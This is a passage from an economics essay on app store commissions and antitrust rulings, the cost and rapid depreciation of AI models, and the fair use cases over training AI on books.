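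The last figure comes from the FTC's 2023 antitrust suit against Amazon. Amazon replies that sellers can choose whether to buy warehousing and advertising. Amazon also spends money on warehousing for every parcel, so much of that half is not rent.

A 30 percent cut can mean very different profits. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in *Music and Streaming* (2022) that about 55 percent of streaming income went to the owners of recordings and 15 percent to songwriters and their publishers. The streaming services paid all their costs out of the remaining 30 percent, and Spotify did not make a full-year profit until 2024. Spotify cannot sell subscriptions without the three largest record companies, because nobody else can supply their recordings, whereas Apple could lose almost any one developer without losing phone buyers. Teece's theory that profit moves to the scarce complement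 therefore fits apps better than music, where the record companies' own recordings remained scarce.

### How high a fee can go

Suppose the publisher of the novel sells it through an app store that all 20 readers use. Copies cost nothing, so at $10 the publisher earns $100 before the store's fee. It could sell from its own website instead, but only some readers would follow. If 70 percent of readers at every level of interest did, the publisher could earn $70 on its own, so it would accept a fee of up to 30 percent. If only 40 percent did, it would accept up to 60 percent.

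Three things keep people on a platform. Network effects make a service more useful as more people join it, so buyers and sellers gather in the same place. Switching costs are what someone loses by leaving, such as the apps they have already bought. Default placement matters because most people keep whatever option they get first. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion, largely to be the standard search engine in Apple's Safari browser. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had used such contracts to illegally maintain a monopoly, but the next year he let it keep paying for placement if the deals were not exclusive.

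The cost of the first copy also limits the store's fee. The novel costs $60 to write, so nobody would write the next one if the fee were above 40 percent. A store that wants new titles has a reason to stay below that, though it could take a larger fee on existing books.

Platforms usually charge one side and let the other in for free. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole explained in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) that a platform gains by keeping prices low for the group that attracts the other. Most people carry one phone, so a developer who wants to reach iPhone owners has to deal with Apple, whatever Google charges.

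### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the iPhone version of its game *Fortnite* to avoid Apple's commission. Apple removed the game and Epic sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2021 that Apple had not broken antitrust law, but she ordered it to let developers link to other payment methods. Fortune (2024) reports that the Supreme Court turned down both sides' appeals in January 2024, and that Apple then said it would collect 12 or 27 percent of purchases made outside its payment system.

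The novel example shows why the fee on links mattered so much. Suppose 90 percent of readers would follow a link to the publisher's website. If links are free, the publisher can earn $90 from them, so the store cannot charge more than 10 percent. If the store takes 27 percent of sales through links, the publisher earns only $65.70 from them. That is less than the $70 it keeps from $100 of sales in the store after paying 30 percent, so the store loses nothing by allowing links.

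Gonzalez Rogers agreed with Epic that the fee had in effect nullified her order. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt and told it to stop charging any commission on these purchases, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. That December the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but thought a complete ban went too far. The judges said Apple was "entitled to some compensation" for the use of its intellectual property, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025), and sent the case back for Gonzalez Rogers to set a rate based on the costs of handling linked purchases.

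Nobody has settled that rate. The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Epic urged the justices in November to reject the appeal, with support from 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft. So far, after six years of litigation, Apple has kept its antitrust victory but collects no commission on its American links.

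### Epic v. Google

Epic did better against Google, although Android was the more open system. Android phones can run apps from other stores, but Google had discouraged phone makers from installing those stores. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had monopolised the distribution of Android apps and the billing for them. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside its own store, Google Play, and share its catalogue with them for several years.

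The two companies then tried to replace that order with a settlement. Google would not have had to carry rival stores, but it would have lowered its fees and allowed more freedom over payment. The companies had also agreed a separate business partnership, which press reports valued at $800 million. Bloomberg's *Google Antitrust Accord Over Its App Store Meets Skeptical Judge* (2026) describes Donato asking repeatedly whether this was a "sweetheart deal" at other companies' expense. Tsai (2026), in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*, collects later coverage, including an analysis for the court by the MIT economist Nancy Rose, who thought the settlement was unlikely to let rivals overcome their disadvantage in network effects soon enough.

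Google and Epic withdrew the settlement in July 2026, so the 2024 order now applies. Since July 22, rival stores have been able to enrol in the American version of Google Play for $5,000 a year and offer its apps, except those whose developers opt out (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*). This change is aimed at network effects, because a new store can start with a full catalogue. But the technology writer John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, guesses that all the big developers apart from game makers will opt out.

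Google also cut its fees on June 30 in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, according to Feng's *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play* (2026). It now charges separate fees for its store and its billing system. The billing fee is 5 percent, and the store fee is 10 percent on subscriptions and on a developer's first $1 million a year. On other sales, the store fee can reach 25 percent, according to MacRumors' *Google Lowering Play Store Fees and Allowing Alternative Payments Worldwide* (2026), so developers who use Google's billing could still pay 30 percent on some sales. Mobilegamer.biz estimates in *Google Play opens up billing options and lowers store fees* that most large developers who keep Google's billing will pay 25 percent.

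Google still collects the store fee when a customer pays through a link, so a developer who sends buyers elsewhere saves only the 5 percent and has to pay another payment processor out of that.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union wrote rules in advance instead of waiting for lawsuits. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, requires them to allow rival app stores and to let developers tell customers, free of charge, about cheaper offers elsewhere. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting such offers. In July 2026 it fined Google €430 million for the same kind of breach and €460 million for favouring its own services in search results. The Commission accepted that Google may charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but found that its fees were too high and lasted too long (*Commission fines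 Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

Apple announced new European terms in August 2026, after talks with the Commission. These are the standard rates Apple and Google now charge on digital sales.

| Store | Sale through the store's payment system | Sale through a link to the developer's website |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, United States | 30% | Nothing while the Epic case continues |
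| Apple, European Union | 26% | 15% |
| Apple, Japan | 26% | 15% |
| Google, United States, Britain and European Economic Area | 10 to 25%, plus 5% | 10 to 25% |

Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* gives the European rates, which took effect on October 1, and TidBITS (2026) gives the Japanese rates, which followed a new competition law there. China has no such law, but Apple cut its standard rate there from 30 to 25 percent in March 2026 under pressure from regulators (Caixin, *Apple to Cut App Store Commissions in China Amid Scrutiny*, 2026).

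Apple's European prices show roughly what it charges for each part of the service. A developer who uses another payment processor inside the app pays Apple 20 percent, and using Apple's payment system adds 6 points. Developers pay 5 percent on apps installed from outside the App Store, a fee that Apple says covers its tools and technology. That leaves about 15 points for the store, including review, search, promotion and access to its customers.

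This is a cut for most developers, who had stayed on the old 30 percent terms, but not necessarily for those who had accepted Apple's alternative terms in 2024. They were paying about 20 percent, plus €0.50 for each first annual installation above a million, and now pay 26 percent. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* argues that the 15 percent charge on links restricts offers that the act was meant to make free. It also objects that the Commission negotiated the terms in private and that, without a formal decision, developers have nothing to challenge in court. The Commission has welcomed the terms, while Epic calls them illegal.

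Rivals to Apple's App Store have had a hard start. In February 2026, the software company MacPaw closed Setapp Mobile, one of the first alternative iPhone app stores in Europe, and blamed Apple's complex and changing terms.

### Lower fees and the price of an app

Apple argues that cutting its commission does nothing for users. *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?* (Choi, 2025), a study that Apple paid for, compares the prices of about 21,000 products in the three months before and after their developers joined Apple's alternative European terms, between March and September 2024. The commission typically fell by 10 percentage points. Developers held or raised the price of 91 percent of the products and kept most of the €20.1 million they saved, and 86 percent of the saving went to companies outside the EU.

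Apple's funding is a reason for caution, but the result matches what theory predicts for a good that costs nothing to copy. A commission takes the same share of the publisher's income at every price, so if $10 is the most profitable price without a commission, it is also the most profitable with one. On $100 of sales, cutting the commission from 30 to 20 percent gives the publisher $10 more and leaves the price unchanged. If each copy cost $10 to print, a 30 percent commission would raise the most profitable price from $15 to $17.14, and cutting the commission would lower it.

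Some digital sellers have costs on each sale. Spotify pays most of what it earns to music owners, so it could not absorb Apple's 30 percent commission. For a time it charged $12.99 a month to people who subscribed on an iPhone and $9.99 to everyone else. In October 2025 a British tribunal ruled in *Kent v Apple*, a claim on behalf of about 36 million people, that developers had passed half of Apple's overcharge on to consumers. Digital Policy Alert reports that the tribunal put a competitive commission at 17.5 percent for distributing apps and 10 percent for handling payments. Apple sought to appeal.

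Choi's comparison also leaves out apps that nobody has written yet. The novel would never appear at a 45 percent fee, which would leave its publisher $55, but it would be worth writing at a 30 percent fee, which would leave $70. A lower fee may therefore help users by bringing new products, which would take longer than a few months to arrive.

### Landlords

The economist Yanis Varoufakis thinks platforms have replaced capitalism with something closer to feudalism. In *Technofeudalism* (2023) he describes the App Store and Amazon's marketplace as estates whose owners take a cut of all the business done there. In his account, developers and sellers are vassals, and users are serfs because their posts, ratings and searches are unpaid work that improves a system the owner controls.

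In *Algorithmic Attention Rents* (2023), Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato argue that platforms can make money from their control over what users see. Users can look at only a few results, and they trust the platform to choose them. A young platform shows the best ones because it needs to attract people. Once users and sellers are unlikely to leave, it can fill the top places with advertisements and charge sellers for positions they used to get free. Users pay no fee but get worse results. In related work on Amazon, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues found that the most-clicked advertised products were 17 percent more expensive than the unpaid ones. Amazon earned $56 billion from advertising in 2024.

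The main weakness in the comparison with landlords is that nobody made the land, whereas Apple built the iPhone and pays to review apps and block fraud. Part of its commission is therefore not rent. Epic's accounting expert estimated that the App Store's operating margin was above 75 percent, and Gonzalez Rogers found the estimate reasonable. Apple objected that nobody can calculate a margin for the store alone, because it does not divide shared costs between its products. Even if the true margin were much lower, the fees would probably still contain a good deal of rent.

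### What users get for nothing

Free services barely register in national income, because nobody pays for them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to value them in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019) by offering people a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated sum. They varied the sum to find the amount at which half would accept.

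| Service | Sum at which half of Americans would give it up for a year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| E-mail | $8,414 |
| Online maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Social media | $322 |

These choices were hypothetical, and people tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. For Facebook, the economists made some of the offers real, and participants had to stay off the site for a month to collect the money. The median amount people required was about $48 for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Facebook earned about $84 from each American and Canadian user in 2017, less than a fifth of the roughly $456 that $38 a month adds up to over a year.

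By these numbers, users gain far more than the companies do. But users may value these services partly because everyone else is on them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For such a service, the amount people want in return for giving it up is a poor guide to whether they are better off because it exists.

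The search figure has a different problem because it measures the value of all search engines together. If Google closed, most people would use Bing, so Google adds far less than $17,530 a year and could be keeping a large share of what it adds. Both views can therefore be right, because search is worth a great deal to its users and the company that controls the main way in can still charge advertisers much more than its costs. Testing the landlord argument requires evidence about what users and sellers would get from the next-best platform, which is the hardest part to measure.

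### Nordhaus's 2.2 percent

Long before app stores, economists asked how much of an invention's value the inventor keeps. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) considers an innovation that cuts the cost of a product from *C*₀ to *C*₁. The innovator keeps a share α of the saving, so the new price is *C*₁ + α(*C*₀ − *C*₁). If the cost falls from $10 to $8 and α is 7 percent, the price falls to $8.14 and the innovator makes 14 cents a unit. This profit is called Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and excludes a normal return on the investment and its risk.

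Imitators and better products then reduce the innovator's profit. Nordhaus assumes that this profit shrinks at a rate λ, so after θ years the innovator keeps α*e*^(−λθ) of the saving. If λ is 20 percent a year, the 14 cents falls to about 5 cents after five years. New innovations keep arriving, and if productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the average profit margin over cost settles at α*h*/(λ − *h*).

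Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the present value of the social gain from their innovations, with a range from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. His central values are that innovators first capture 7 percent of the gain and that this share shrinks by 20 percent a year. He based the 7 percent on American business data for 1948 to 2001, measuring how far profit margins rose when productivity grew faster. His eight estimates ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 percent. He took the 20 percent from research on how long owners renew patents. The calculation also assumes 3 percent economic growth and a 10 percent discount rate.

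Nordhaus does not print the formula for this last step, so what follows is a reconstruction. Let the saving be worth $1 in the first year and grow at rate *g*, and let the discount rate be *r*. Its present value to society is 1/(*r* − *g*). The innovator's part also shrinks at rate λ, so it is worth α/(*r* − *g* + λ). Dividing the second by the first gives the innovator's share:

α(*r* − *g*)/(*r* − *g* + λ)

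With *r* = 10 percent, *g* = 3 percent and λ = 20 percent, this is α × 0.07/0.27. It gives 1.8 percent when α is 7 percent, and about 2.2 percent when α is 8.3 percent, the average of his eight estimates. Over all the values of α and λ that he tried, it gives roughly 0.6 to 3.1 percent, so he may have used a slightly different formula for the range. Either way, the conclusion that innovators keep a few percent still holds.

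Nordhaus used the result to explain the collapse of technology shares after 2000. He calculated that faster productivity growth would have made the new internet and computer firms worth $5.8 trillion more if they could keep 90 percent of the gains they produced, but only $410 billion more if they kept 7 percent. In a 2005 version of the paper, he blamed the bubble on an "alchemist fallacy". He expected information firms to do worse than others, because copying and sending information costs so little that property rights in it would lose value and profits would fade sooner. His example was the encyclopedia, which had once taken a large staff of scholars to imitate and was now free online.

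He was right about encyclopedias. Microsoft closed Encarta, one of the products he named, in 2009, after Wikipedia had made it hard to sell. The fall in record companies' income after 2000 also fits his forecast. But income rose at the companies through which people reach information.

| Company | Net profit in 2004 | Net profit in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, now Alphabet | $0.4 billion | $100 billion |
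| Apple | $0.3 billion | $94 billion |
| Microsoft | $8 billion | $88 billion |
| Meta, founded as Facebook in 2004 | None | $62 billion |
| Amazon | $0.6 billion | $59 billion |

Together the five earned about $400 billion in one year, nearly as much as the increase in value that Nordhaus thought plausible for the sector in the 1990s. Inflation explains very little of this, since consumer prices rose by about two-thirds over the period. The totals overstate the profits he had in mind because they include ordinary returns on investment and earnings from foreign sales and physical phones. They are still evidence against his forecast that such profits would fade quickly. At a decay rate of 20 percent a year, less than 2 percent of an innovator's initial advantage is left after 20 years, but Google still handled almost 90 percent of American searches more than 20 years after it started.

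Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 percent could still be right even though his forecast was wrong. If profits decayed at only 2 percent a year, an innovator with an α of 7 percent would keep 5.4 percent of the gain by the formula above, and could never keep more than 7 percent. A small share of an enormous gain can still be a large profit. Nordhaus missed that a rival can cheaply copy an encyclopedia, but not the habits of a billion users or a contract for the first place on their phones.

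### Scores on the five measures

| Measure | Phone apps, compared with software sold in boxes | App stores in late 2026, compared with 2020 | Free search and social media, compared with printed reference books and newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Little change in copyright | Looser: courts and the DMA limit a store's right to refuse rivals and links | Little change in copyright |
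| Contract terms | Tighter: developers must accept the store's terms and commission | Looser, though Google and, in Europe, Apple still charge for links | Tighter: users accept data collection |
| Technical controls | Tighter, most of all on iPhones | Looser in the EU, in Japan and on American Android phones | Tighter: the company decides what appears first |
| Enforcement | Tighter: a store can remove an app at once | Aimed at the platforms, with fines and a contempt finding | Aimed at the platforms, in antitrust cases |
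| Access and price | Much wider, and many apps are free | Lower fees for many developers, with little change in what users pay | Much wider, and free apart from the advertising |

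## What is cheap and what is still scarce in AI?

An encyclopedia on disc, a song file and a phone app all have a large fixed cost and a marginal cost close to zero. Similarly, an AI developer spends a great deal on training a model, and the resulting file costs almost nothing to copy. But each answer requires running the model on expensive chips. Someone may also have to check the answer, and somebody bears the loss if it is wrong.

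### Four costs

| Cost | Rough size | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day | $100 million to $1 billion | Nothing, once training ends |
| Copying the finished model | A few dollars | The number of copies |
| Answering a query | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars | The length of the work |
| Checking the answer and taking responsibility for it | From nothing to far more than the query | What a mistake would cost, and how hard it is to spot |

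Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The training figures come from estimates cited in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). Copying the weights is trivial by comparison. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, about as much as 30 DVDs.

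Running the model costs money. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computer does roughly two calculations with every weight for each token. A 500-word answer from Llama 3.3 therefore takes about 90 trillion calculations. In Romer's terms, the weights are the recipe, but the chip is rival because time used for one person's answer is not available for another's.

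The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, recently rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If an H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, each million costs 76 cents. Electricity is a small part of that. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, or 1 to 20 cents per million tokens at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

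When a developer publishes its weights, any company can host the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. In the novel example, free copying took the price to zero. If each reading used $2 of chip time, competing hosts would lower the price only to $2. Eighteen people would read the novel, and none of the $36 they paid would go towards the cost of writing it.

Hosts charge different prices for the same open-weight model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, sent test questions to competing hosts of six such models. For one small model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. Hosts that charged more generally answered faster but not more accurately. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five points below the most accurate one. Hosts compress and run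 the same weights in different ways, so a buyer who wants cheap, accurate answers has to test the hosts.

Testing is part of the fourth cost, which Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, write as a formula. When an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, takes some action, the marginal cost is

*C* + *r* × *p*

where *C* is the computing cost, *p* is the chance of a mistake and *r* is what the mistake would cost. Suppose an agent makes a $10,000 payment, has a 1 percent chance of losing the whole sum, and uses 50 cents of computing. The expected loss is $100, so free computing would cut the total by only half a percent. Klein and Wieczorek call this a permanent floor under the cost of AI, because *r* depends on the size of the transaction and does not fall as chips improve. But the floor is only as permanent as the error rate. If the agent's chance of failure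 dropped to one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1. Klein and Wieczorek also run a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, and they offer no data on how large these losses are in practice.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking work stays expensive while doing it gets cheaper, because it can take a long time to find out whether work was right and few people have the expertise to judge it. It predicts that firms will still use agents but skip the checks, so hidden mistakes will pile up. The open-source maintainers who limit AI-written contributions instead accept less work than they could get.

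### Why a cheaper token can mean a bigger bill

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of output as good as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, fell from about $60 per million tokens to less than $1.50 in two years. The paper attributes the drop to better chips, a price war, and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

Klein and Wieczorek argue that such price falls will not make AI too cheap to charge for. They rely on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it. Total spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Cheap tokens make it worthwhile to let a model reason for longer, working through intermediate steps and checking them before it answers. In test runs collected by *The Reasoning Tax* (2026),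 this hidden reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of what users paid for generated tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding tasks done by agents used on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a reasoning question answered in one go. Most of the cost was for reading, because the model usually rereads everything so far in each round of an agent's work. If each of 50 rounds adds 2,000 tokens, the agent generates or collects only 100,000 tokens but reads 2.55 million.

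The cost of a task can easily rise while the price per token falls, because newer tasks can use far more tokens. In early 2023, a question that used 1,000 tokens at $60 per million cost 6 cents. An agent that uses 3.5 million tokens, mostly for reading, at an average of 30 cents per million costs $1.05. The price per token is 200 times lower, but the bill is more than 17 times higher. Klein and Wieczorek point out that this is awkward for software companies, which used to sell unlimited use for a fixed monthly fee because an extra user cost them almost nothing. With AI features, heavy users can cost more than they pay, so companies are moving towards charging by use.

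When prices fall, spending rises only if buyers have more tasks worth paying for, and for a time they clearly did. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) cites an estimate that business spending on generative AI rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2025, while prices were falling quickly.

The evidence since then is weaker. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks the average price per token that American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips 2026) reports that by October this price had fallen 48 percent from its February peak. Usage kept rising, but spending stayed flat in August and September because usage grew only enough to offset the falling price. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026), the monthly letter of Ramp's chief economist, reports that spending rose 1.65 percent in October to a new peak.

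Businesses have also started to economise on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that frontier models' share of usage among Ramp's customers fell from 53 to 45 percent in about a month, as companies steered employees to cheaper models. There is some reason to do this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agents succeeded less often on the problems that used the most tokens, probably because those problems were harder, and *The Reasoning Tax* found that extra reasoning effort often brought only small gains in accuracy. Ramp's figures cover only a few months at one company, but they are some evidence against unlimited demand for tokens.

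### How fast a model loses its value

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens to an AI model's sales after its release. They used OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to nearly every developer's models and switch between them by changing a short piece of text in their code. From 437 archived copies of its pages and its own published data, they reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 for 358 versions from 41 developers. They compared the versions' capabilities by putting their benchmark scores on a common scale. A version's weights stay the same after release, so any loss of value has to come from the other models on the market.

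The price of a given level of AI capability fell by an estimated 71 percent a year, with speed and other features held constant. At that rate, work that costs $10 today would cost $2.90 in a year and 84 cents in two.

AI capability became cheaper because new versions offered more of it per dollar. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of weekly observations. Weighted by use, the prices of existing versions rose by about 11 percent a year, because launch discounts on two popular models ended. Buyers took most of the gain as better models, since the average price they paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year. Developers may be starting to cut the prices of existing models, as Roytburg reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent in 2026.

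An older version therefore loses customers even though its price stays the same. Zhang and colleagues measured each version's share of the marketplace's revenue from its fourth week on sale, after programmers had time to adopt it. The typical frontier version lost half its share in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks and 96 percent in a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025. Its price never changed, but it lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

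Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, but they lost none of their share of translation.

To find out who took the lost share, the economists had to separate a version's declining appeal from improvements in its alternatives. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, stay equally attractive, so any fall in their combined share measures how much everything else has improved. By this method, newer versions from rival developers took 84 percent of the lost share and the developer's own newer versions took 14 percent. Price cuts on older models accounted for essentially none of it.

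The four-fifths figure is less certain than the speed of the decline. It rests on 28 frontier versions that were still selling after a year. Replacing the 26 weeks with any number from 12 to 45 keeps the figure between 76 and 90 percent, but using 52 weeks lowers it to 53 percent. A comparison with periods without new rivals cannot confirm it either, because versions lost about 23 percent of their share in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared and about 21 percent in the rare four-week periods when none did.

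A simple formula predicts the decline fairly well. A version's share shrinks each year at the rate

θ(1 − *s*)*g*

where *g* is how fast the alternatives improve, *s* is the version's own share of the market and θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability. The unit of capability is the typical spread between models on the market. The estimate of θ is 2.74, which means that a model one unit better than another wins about 15 times the share. With *g* at 1.03 units a year and *s* at 1.6 percent, the formula gives 2.78, and the measured figure is 2.56.

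These rates are in log points, which economists use for large changes. A fall of *x* log points leaves *e*^(−*x*) of the starting value, so a fall of 2.56 log points leaves about 8 percent.

| What loses value | Log points a year | Lost in a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version's share of revenue | 3.2 | 96% | About 11 weeks |
| A developer's lead in capability | 0.5 to 0.7 | 39 to 50% | 12 to 17 months |

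The bottom row covers what a developer carries into its next models, such as its data, methods and partly trained models. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from how quickly the other leading developers caught up after one pulled ahead. Most of what lasts from a year of AI development is therefore the ability to make the next version. Even that ability fades faster than the 20 percent a year at which Nordhaus assumed innovators lose their profits, though a lead in capability is not the same as profit.

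Developers struggle to recover the training cost of a version from that version alone because its life is so short. If the market grows about as fast as the largest developers' revenue, and 60 cents of each dollar is left after running costs, a version that cost $500 million to train must reach annualized revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion within a month of launch to recover that cost. Developers can still afford to continue because they build several versions on one base and use what they learn in the next.

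OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose owners usually move everyone to the new model at once. A version's share can also fall much faster than its revenue. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the typical version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest developers, the drop would have been 67 to 78 percent. Versions that developers withdrew before the year ended had lost share faster.

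### Chips, power, people and data

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has held its value much better than a one-year-old AI model. Jeong (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, 22 percent more than a month before, because companies that could not get newer chips rented old ones instead. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Rents are volatile, and by mid-October EconoTimes found H100s advertised at $3.53 an hour but renting for $2.74.

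These rents are hard to reconcile with the view in *AI Token Futures Market* (March 2026) that suppliers had spare capacity and were selling tokens below cost to win customers. Tokens became cheaper during 2026 even though chips did not. Phillips's sources attribute this to price cuts, buyers choosing cheaper models, and caching, in which the provider saves its work on text an agent has already read and charges less to read it again.

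Power is scarce because a data centre needs a great deal of it in one place, even though a million tokens use only a few cents' worth. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in an area that includes northern Virginia's data centres, is paying power stations $329 a day for each megawatt they keep available in the year that began in June 2026, up from $29 two years earlier. Data centres are only part of the reason for the increase, since old plants also closed and PJM changed how it counts capacity. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power.

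The best-known shortage is of top AI researchers, a few of whom Meta offered packages reportedly worth more than $100 million in 2025. Most businesses are short of time from employees who can set the work and judge the result. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examines when Ramp's customers use AI. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for a seventh (14.3 percent) of weekly tokens. Its share was 9.8 percent at the end of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of company card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work, though some of the pattern may reflect tasks, such as customer requests, that mostly arrive on weekdays.

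Klein and Wieczorek expect the lasting advantage to come from private records of how a business works, such as its contracts, e-mails and negotiations. An AI service that handles a company's contracts can learn which clauses cause delays, which a rival with the same model could not learn without those records. The argument is plausible, but they do not test it.

Private data also differ from the other scarce inputs because they are nonrival. Two companies cannot use the same chip-hour, megawatt or working day, but every legal software company could learn from the same file of contracts at once. Like the novel, the file is scarce only while its owner can keep others from using it.

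## Who owns what AI learns from and what it produces?

Today's AI models learned mostly from published books, news articles, forum posts and computer code, which a developer can copy for almost nothing. A company's contracts and e-mails are scarce by comparison because it never publishes them. Training starts with copying the texts, and copyright covers copying, so the developer needs either the owners' permission or an exception in the law. A program then runs through the texts, predicts each next token and adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The finished model doesn't contain a library of the texts, though it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often.

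### The fair use test

American developers rely on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. The market effect usually counts most, followed by the purpose.

When judges consider the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new instead of replacing the original. A federal appeals court relied on this in 2015 when it let Google scan millions of library books for a search engine that showed only short extracts. The Supreme Court narrowed the idea in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), holding that adding new expression to a photograph was not enough when the new picture went to a magazine for much the same purpose as the old one.

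The market factor in fair use involves circular reasoning. Suppose a developer copies a novel to train a model, and the publisher says it would have charged $5 for permission. Whether the lost $5 is a harm depends on whether the publisher had a right to charge, which is what the court has to decide. If every lost fee counted, no use would be fair. In a 1994 case about scientists at Texaco who photocopied journal articles, an appeals court in New York counted only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Under that rule, each licence one developer buys makes it a little harder for the next developer to claim fair use.

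### Bartz and Kadrey

Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books from shadow libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three writers sued. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. He found it highly transformative, and the writers had not claimed that Anthropic's model, Claude, gave its users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for a central library", he wrote, as quoted in JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

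Two days later another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit brought by thirteen authors. He agreed with Alsup that training was transformative but disagreed about its effect on the market. Alsup had compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because a model lets one person quickly produce countless competing works. He expected this "market dilution" to make training without permission unlawful in many cases. Meta won because the authors had barely raised the point and offered no evidence for it.

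Dilution works as in the earlier example, where good free novels cut the publisher's profit from $100 to $25 even though its copyright was intact. The main objection to Chhabria's theory is that copyright has never protected authors from rivals who copy none of their words. He answers that the developer did copy the words, during training, and that the competition results from that copying. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training as a harm because the reasoning would be circular.

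The rulings also differ on piracy. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reads *Bartz* as making lawful sourcing "a threshold requirement" for fair use. Meta had also used shadow libraries, which Chhabria considered relevant but not decisive. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

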